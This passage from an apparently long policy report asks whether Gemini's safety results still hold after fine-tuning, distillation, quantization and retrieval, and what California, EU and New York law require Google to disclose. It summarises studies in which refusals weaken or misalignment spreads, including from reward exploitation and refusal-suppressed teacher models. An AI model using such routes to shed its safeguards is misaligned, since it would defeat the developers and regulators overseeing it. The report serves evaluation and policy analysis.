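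Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of the training data from the task. They trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, each on bad examples from one of 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical tutoring or summaries of sports texts. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. Further training on good examples from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero. The researchers used Gemini models to generate the data and score the answers, but did not test Gemini itself.

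Google is unlikely to train a product's model on advice it knows to be bad, but Li and colleagues point out that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, when a model found ways to exploit its reward. If the scoring in Google's reinforcement learning for AI Mode had a loophole, the effects might go beyond inaccurate answers. Tests would be most likely to detect them by using questions like those people ask in Search, since misalignment is strongest on prompts similar to the training data.

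### Traits that pass from teacher to student

In what researchers call subliminal learning, a student model picks up traits that its teacher's answers don't visibly contain. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers before this training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference chose the cat in 2.9%.

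Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, measured subliminal learning in Gemma and Llama and warn that standard checks of the training data would miss it. However, the effect seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. It peaked at certain sizes of LoRA adapter, the common two-matrix design, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

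The effect also depended on the instruction given with the question. One Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the researchers used the same standing instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

Weakened refusals can spread from teacher to student in a similar way to a harmless preference for wolves. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in two teacher models to varying degrees, had them answer harmless prompts and trained students on those answers. They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts on each model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most compromised teacher complied with 92% and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher. In Llama-2-7B, a teacher that complied with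 45% produced a student that complied with only 5%, but a teacher that complied with 97% produced a student that complied with 33%.

Askin and colleagues compared different ways of distilling a misaligned teacher into Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and Llama did so 6.7% of the time before distillation. Students trained on varied everyday prompts reached between 58% and 72%, depending on the method. Even students trained only on their own answers, with the teacher scoring each word, reached 67%. Filtering the teacher's text could not have protected these students, because they never saw any of it. With mathematics problems as the prompts, students reached only 25% to 32%, so the choice of prompts affected how much misalignment they inherited.

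*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made student models from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. All these studies of refusals and misalignment trained adapters, so the effects they found may be weaker or absent when a developer trains a whole model.

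*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal transfer is also most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although training data on a wide range of subjects can carry traits between different models. Google pre-trained the small Gemma 4 models behind Nano 4 separately, so they are less likely to inherit a hidden trait from a large Gemini model. The risk would be greater if Google distilled a product's model from another version of the same model. None of these experiments measured whether students inherit knowledge of weapons or hacking.

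### Refusals and ability after quantization

Two studies from 2026 show that quantization often leaves refusals unchanged, but that developers can't assume it will, even though it involves no new examples. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine of the compressed versions, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while general quality, measured by how closely answers matched reference answers, held steady or improved. The table gives the changes for four of these versions.

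| Model | Compression method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |

In the same study, another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed refusals by more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar used a Gemma language model to score refusals but didn't test any Gemma models.

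*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, none of them from Google. The standard 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, while the original fulfilled 45.0%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so it wasn't better at recognizing harm. By contrast, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original (24.2% vs. 18.0%) when Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B didn't differ significantly from the original, and neither did the 8-bit copies of any model.

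Kaya also tested random errors as large as the rounding errors. These had almost no effect on average, so the shifts depended on exactly how the weights were rounded. Q4_K_M compression didn't change how often either of the two affected models refused. Llama-3.2-3B refused less after one kind of 4-bit compression in Kadadekar's tests and more after another kind in Kaya's, although the two sets of tests also used different prompts. A refusal score for full-precision Gemma 4 can't replace a test of the compressed model that Google puts on phones.

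Neither study tested knowledge of weapons or skill at hacking. Rounding is unlikely to add either, but a finding that the original model lacks a dangerous ability applies to the compressed copy only if the testers got past the original's refusals. If the original scored badly because it declined to answer, a copy that refuses less could score much better with the same knowledge.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

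Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves a model's weights unchanged but can still change what the model refuses. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including Gemma-7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each question alone and then with five paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia. Eight models answered unsafely much more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the most robust.

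Harmful content in the paragraphs explains only a small part of this. About 95% of the sets contained no harmful answer, and the Llama model still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. Models sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. They also sometimes added their own knowledge, which they had not revealed without the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarize sources doesn't resemble the requests that models learn to refuse in safety training.

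Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 3.4% to 2.2% when the paragraphs were safe. But on harmless questions with retrieved documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. It was apparently just bad at using documents, so its result is not reassuring about a Gemini model that uses them well.

In a follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five newer open models, including Gemma-3-12B, on 346 harmful questions. It gave the models the documents directly so that search quality couldn't affect the results. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

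| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The researchers rated harmfulness separately, and every model was again most harmful when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so, while Phi was slightly more harmful and Qwen clearly more. The follow-up therefore supports the warning about harmless documents for some models but not for Gemma 3.

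Gemma's rise from 25.7% to 74.9% also matters for capability results, because a test without retrieval could understate what a product with retrieval can do. But anyone could find these answers in Wikipedia, so the rise isn't evidence of serious help with weapons. The experiments also left out the protections of a finished product. For example, Google tries to keep AI Overviews off dangerous topics, which might matter more than how the model handles retrieved documents.

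### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The best evidence for relying on safety results after a model is modified comes from OpenAI, which released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Anyone could train these models further, so testing only the released versions would have missed much of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore did what they expected from a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, then made it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser.

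OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, another of its models, that did not refuse harmful requests. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organization, the two were about equal. The modified model was weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

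The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, so applying even these results to the released model requires a small inference. They also didn't train the model to be better at AI research, because they thought it was too far from the threshold for that capability for further training to matter.

In October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the earlier worst-case work "cross applies" to them because the company had added no biological or cybersecurity data. Google relies on earlier testing in the same way, but OpenAI's test was much stronger. General ability also hardly changed. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, the larger model averaged 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting,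 compared with 81.3% before the fine-tuning.

OpenAI measured the safeguards again to check whether they had carried over, and some had changed considerably. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers about self-harm methods | 91.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| Avoiding threatening hate speech | 89.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 79.7% |
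| Resisting prompt injection | 78.0% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 99.3% | 88.1% | 86.7% |

OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chatting with users, so the declines matter less than they would in a consumer product. They still show how far safeguard scores can fall after fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, even when the developer is confident that it added no dangerous ability.

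### Why a worst-case bound carries over better than a refusal rate

Suppose a developer measures dangerous biology skill on a scale where 80 is the threshold. The released model scores 40. Testers remove its refusals, train it on biology and give it a browser, which raises its score to 60. If a product team later trains the model to write short search answers, the new version could score 38 or 45, but it is very unlikely to exceed 60, because the team did far less than the testers to improve its biology skill. The developer can conclude that the product is below the threshold without knowing its exact score.

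Let C(M) be the dangerous capability of model M, and let A be the set of changes that the testers' effort covers. Let B be the highest value of C(a(M)) for any change a in A. Then C(p(M)) ≤ B for every product change p in A, so if B is below the threshold, the dangerous capability of any product made with such a change is too.

A model's refusal rate before modification doesn't limit its rate afterward. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests might refuse 99% after one kind of training and 60% after another. The worst-case test avoids this problem because the testers have already removed the refusals, so fine-tuning or quantization can't invalidate the result by weakening them.

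However, the testers can only estimate B from the best score they reach, and someone with better methods might reach a higher one. The argument also requires the product's change to be in A. New biology data or a new tool could put it outside, which is why OpenAI's statement about the training data matters. OpenAI's condition was stricter than the argument requires, since the worst-case training had also included biology data, but the extra strictness leaves a useful margin for error.

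Google could make the same argument for a product's model if it tested the original this way. The current Framework no longer mentions fine-tuning when it describes the tests. If Google's testers don't fine-tune the model, their results are a less reliable upper limit on what a fine-tuned version could do. For Search, the tests would also need to include retrieval. The argument works only when the worst case is below the threshold, so it couldn't replace safeguards on a model such as Gemini 4 Argon.

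The table marks whether the evidence supports carrying each kind of result over to a changed model, opposes it or is missing.

| Change to the model | Capability results | Safeguard results | Google models in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless, unrelated data | Supports, if a worst-case test stayed below the threshold | Opposes: refusals often weaken | Gemma 2 |
| Further training on biology or hacking | Opposes, unless the worst-case test covered it: gpt-oss improved at biology | Missing for harmless training in these fields | None |
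| Narrow training on bad examples | Missing | Opposes: misalignment can spread widely | Gemma 3 |
| Distillation | Missing for dangerous abilities | Opposes: students can inherit or lose safety behavior | Gemma, for harmless preferences only |
| Quantization | Missing for dangerous abilities, though general quality often holds | Opposes for some 4-bit methods; supports at 8 bits | None |
| Retrieval | Opposes, if the original tests had no retrieval | Opposes for many models; mixed when documents lack the answer | Gemma-7B and Gemma 3 |

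## What laws and outside assessments ask Google to disclose

Outsiders can't run experiments like these on Gemini, because Google doesn't release its weights. They depend on what Google publishes, and until recently Google could choose what to publish. California and the European Union now require some disclosure about the most powerful models, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Google still makes most of the judgments about whether a modified model needs its own disclosure, and in Europe much of the detail goes to a regulator rather than the public.

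### Which modified models California's law covers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

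The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later performs. If Google used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to adapt it for Search, the original model would fall below the threshold, but the Search version would exceed it. A model already above the threshold stays above it after any amount of fine-tuning.

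Gemini Nano, which runs on phones, is almost certainly too small for SB 53 to cover. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A phone model with three billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/250 of the law's threshold. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, so there is little reason to add the computing used to train the teacher model.

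Some specialized models might also fall outside it. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, for example, only returns clicks and keystrokes, so it is arguably not designed for general output. It would be hard to argue this for AI Mode, where people ask about almost anything.

### When a new version needs a new report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

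The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified", so large developers have to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. Google DeepMind uses almost the same term in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, and ties it to the Framework's two conditions for repeating the full assessment. Google therefore apparently uses one test to decide both whether to assess a version again and whether to publish a new report. Since that test requires a gain in ability, Google could conclude that it didn't have to do either for a Search version that only refused requests less often.

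The law gives the Framework some force it didn't have before, because a large developer must now comply with its own framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Google trained a frontier model further for Search and skipped the lighter check that the Framework promises after such training, it could be breaking the law. The attorney general can't enforce steps that the Framework says Google "may" take, such as those for models that are not on the frontier.

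Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and a skipped check would be hard to notice from outside. An employee is the most likely person to report one. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting their company if they have reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law.

The law also covers a narrower range of risks than Google's framework. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The list omits harmful manipulation, the domain where Google's results are least likely to carry over to Search. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the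 same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion would cover much of what AI Overviews repeat from web pages.

### What Google has published in California

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with SB 53 and the EU rules. Google doesn't appear to have done so, according to a GovAI team member's review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer tentatively welcomes this, because separate compliance frameworks seem unnecessary. But readers have to work out which Google documents are meant to satisfy the law.

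Model cards are the obvious place for these disclosures. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind covers many of the required items but leaves the role of outside evaluators, if there were any, to the longer Framework report. The card doesn't mention SB 53 or any version adapted for a product. The law doesn't require it to mention either, unless Google deploys a version that counts as substantially modified.

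Gemini 4 Carbon is a better test of the law, because Google DeepMind's index still had no card for it almost two weeks after the public release. Google doesn't usually disclose how much computing it uses for training, but its strongest model very probably took more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, and if Carbon is new or substantially modified, the report was due by the day of release. It was arguably due earlier, when selected cyber defenders got the model, since SB 53 exempts only releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Google may still have met the deadline, because the law requires it to publish the report on its website, but not in that index. For a covered model, though, a three-week delay like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would now be a violation.

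Large developers that materially modify their frameworks must also publish a justification within 30 days. In its list of changes for version 3.1, Google DeepMind mentions the new Tracked Capability Levels, higher security and "more detail on our risk management process". It doesn't separately mention the added condition for repeating a full assessment. Google might regard the condition as a clarification, or it may have explained it elsewhere.

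### How the EU treats versions of one model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a model's development starts with its large pre-training run, and that any later changes by the same provider are part of the same model. A version of Gemini that Google fine-tunes for Search is therefore normally not a new model in the EU.

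These duties apply even when a company uses a model only in its own products. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a product and puts that product on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but Search clearly doesn't qualify.

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Google said in July 2025 it would sign. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's safety rules and treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model. A risk assessment has to consider the versions that together make up the model's risk, including the most advanced and the widely used ones. The versions in Search are probably among the most widely used of any model.

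Under the Code, Google must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report that describes the versions on the market and how they differ in risks and safeguards. If AI Mode runs a specially trained Gemini, the report should describe how that version differs. Google must also explain its assumptions about how the model will be built into AI systems.

The Code requires an updated report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risk "has been materially undermined". Google's second condition for repeating its full assessment has very similar wording, which suggests that Google wrote it with the Code in mind. Unlike the Code, however, the Framework also requires a gain in ability. The Code's examples of grounds for an update include changes in the model's tendencies, access to new tools and use in different systems, so weaker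 refusals could be enough. If the provider caused the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, likewise says the full process applies before a significant update.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The European Commission also uses the term "similarly safe or safer" for something very close to Google's reliance on earlier results. A provider may apply the term to a model by comparing it with a reference model whose risks the provider has already found acceptable. In outline, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ in other ways that would be expected to raise the risk. The provider has to justify the comparison in its Model Report.

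Gemini 3 Flash might have fitted this description, since Google argued that it was less capable than 3 Pro. Gemini 3.6 Flash would have been a harder case, because it beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark Google listed. Google could have argued that the gains didn't meaningfully increase the risk, but it would have needed to explain why to the regulator in far more detail than a sentence on a model card.

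The public would probably see very little of this. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. If the Flash models qualify as similarly safe or safer, Google's short reliance statements for them are more than the Code requires it to publish.

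The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced any decision about Gemini.

### Google's EU training summaries

The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, has one entry for the Gemini 3 Pro family. It lists seven later members, including 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and describes them as based on Gemini 3 Pro. The list has no Search, Workspace or Chrome version, but Google introduces the list with "such as", so the entry could well cover one that isn't named.

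A second *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, does the same for Gemma 4. It puts E2B and E4B, the bases of Nano 4, in one family, although Google pre-trained each size separately. Google's "family" is therefore a looser group than the versions of a single model under the Framework, and a shared entry in one of these summaries isn't evidence that two models share safety results.

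Both documents are marked version 1, although Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026. Google seems to have published, or at least finished, the documents in the last weeks before the Commission could impose fines.

### New York's RAISE Act

Only New York lawmakers tried to address distillation directly. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a smaller model trained on a frontier model's output if the training used more than $5 million in computing and the smaller model had similar or equivalent capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Those amendments may have removed the distillation clause.

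The clause would probably not have applied to a phone model in any case. At $2 per hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the three-billion-weight model described above would cost about $500,000 to train, and it would be far less capable than its teacher. The clause would have mattered more for a large distilled model, such as one Google built to answer Search queries cheaply at nearly the quality of its flagship.

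### A Search version under the three laws

Suppose Google takes a frontier Gemini model with a published model card, fine-tunes it to write short answers with links, and finds no large gain in ability.

| Law | What Google would have to do | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Carry out the lighter check promised in the Framework; no new transparency report if the version isn't substantially modified | The original model's card |
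| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Describe the version to the AI Office; reassess the risk before launch if the change undermines the earlier justification | Possibly a summary about the original model, and a training summary for the family |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Probably much the same as in California | Probably the original model's card |

A reader in any of these places would still not learn that the Search version existed or how Google had checked it. The AI Office should learn both, which is an improvement over having only Google's word, provided that it has enough staff to read the reports closely. The Code's chairs warned in 2025 that the office needed many more technical experts.

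The laws' requirements would differ more if the original model had reached a Critical Capability Level and the fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. In California, Google would still test for a gain in ability and find none. In the EU, Google would have to reassess the risk before launching the fine-tuned version, because it had relied on the original model's safeguards to justify accepting that model.

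### What Google disclosed to Stanford's index

Outside researchers can ask for more than the law requires, but Google doesn't have to answer. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, giving one point for each question a company answers adequately. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, covers Google's flagship model, so readers would have learned little about a version in Gmail or Search from a good score.

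Google's scores were low even for its flagship model, which received 5 points on the first 20 questions, all about training data. Google earned those points by explaining how websites can opt out of crawling, how it notifies users that their data may be used in training, which models produced synthetic data and for what purpose, and why it filters its data. It declined to answer several other questions, arguing that details about training data could help attackers.

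Seven months later, Google had to answer some similar questions in its EU summary for Gemini 3. The two sets of answers cover different generations of Gemini, but comparing them shows how much a legal requirement changed what Google disclosed.

| Subject | Answer to Stanford (December 2025) | EU summary (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Google's own products | No sources named (0 points) | User chats with Gemini Apps, as an example |
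| Amount of training data | Not disclosed (0 points) | Three broad ranges to choose from for each main type of data |
| Subjects covered | Only general types, such as web documents and code (0 points) | Educational, government, legal and research websites, among others |
| Models that generated training data | The Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families (1 point) | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly fine-tuned internal models |

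The legal requirement produced slightly more information. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.

The last row matters most for modified models. Stanford CRFM gave Google the point for naming model families. In the EU summary, Google again named only a family and added that it may also use fine-tuned versions of internal models. Outsiders would need to know which version was trained on which other version's output to judge the risk of subliminal learning in a Gemini product, and neither document gives this.
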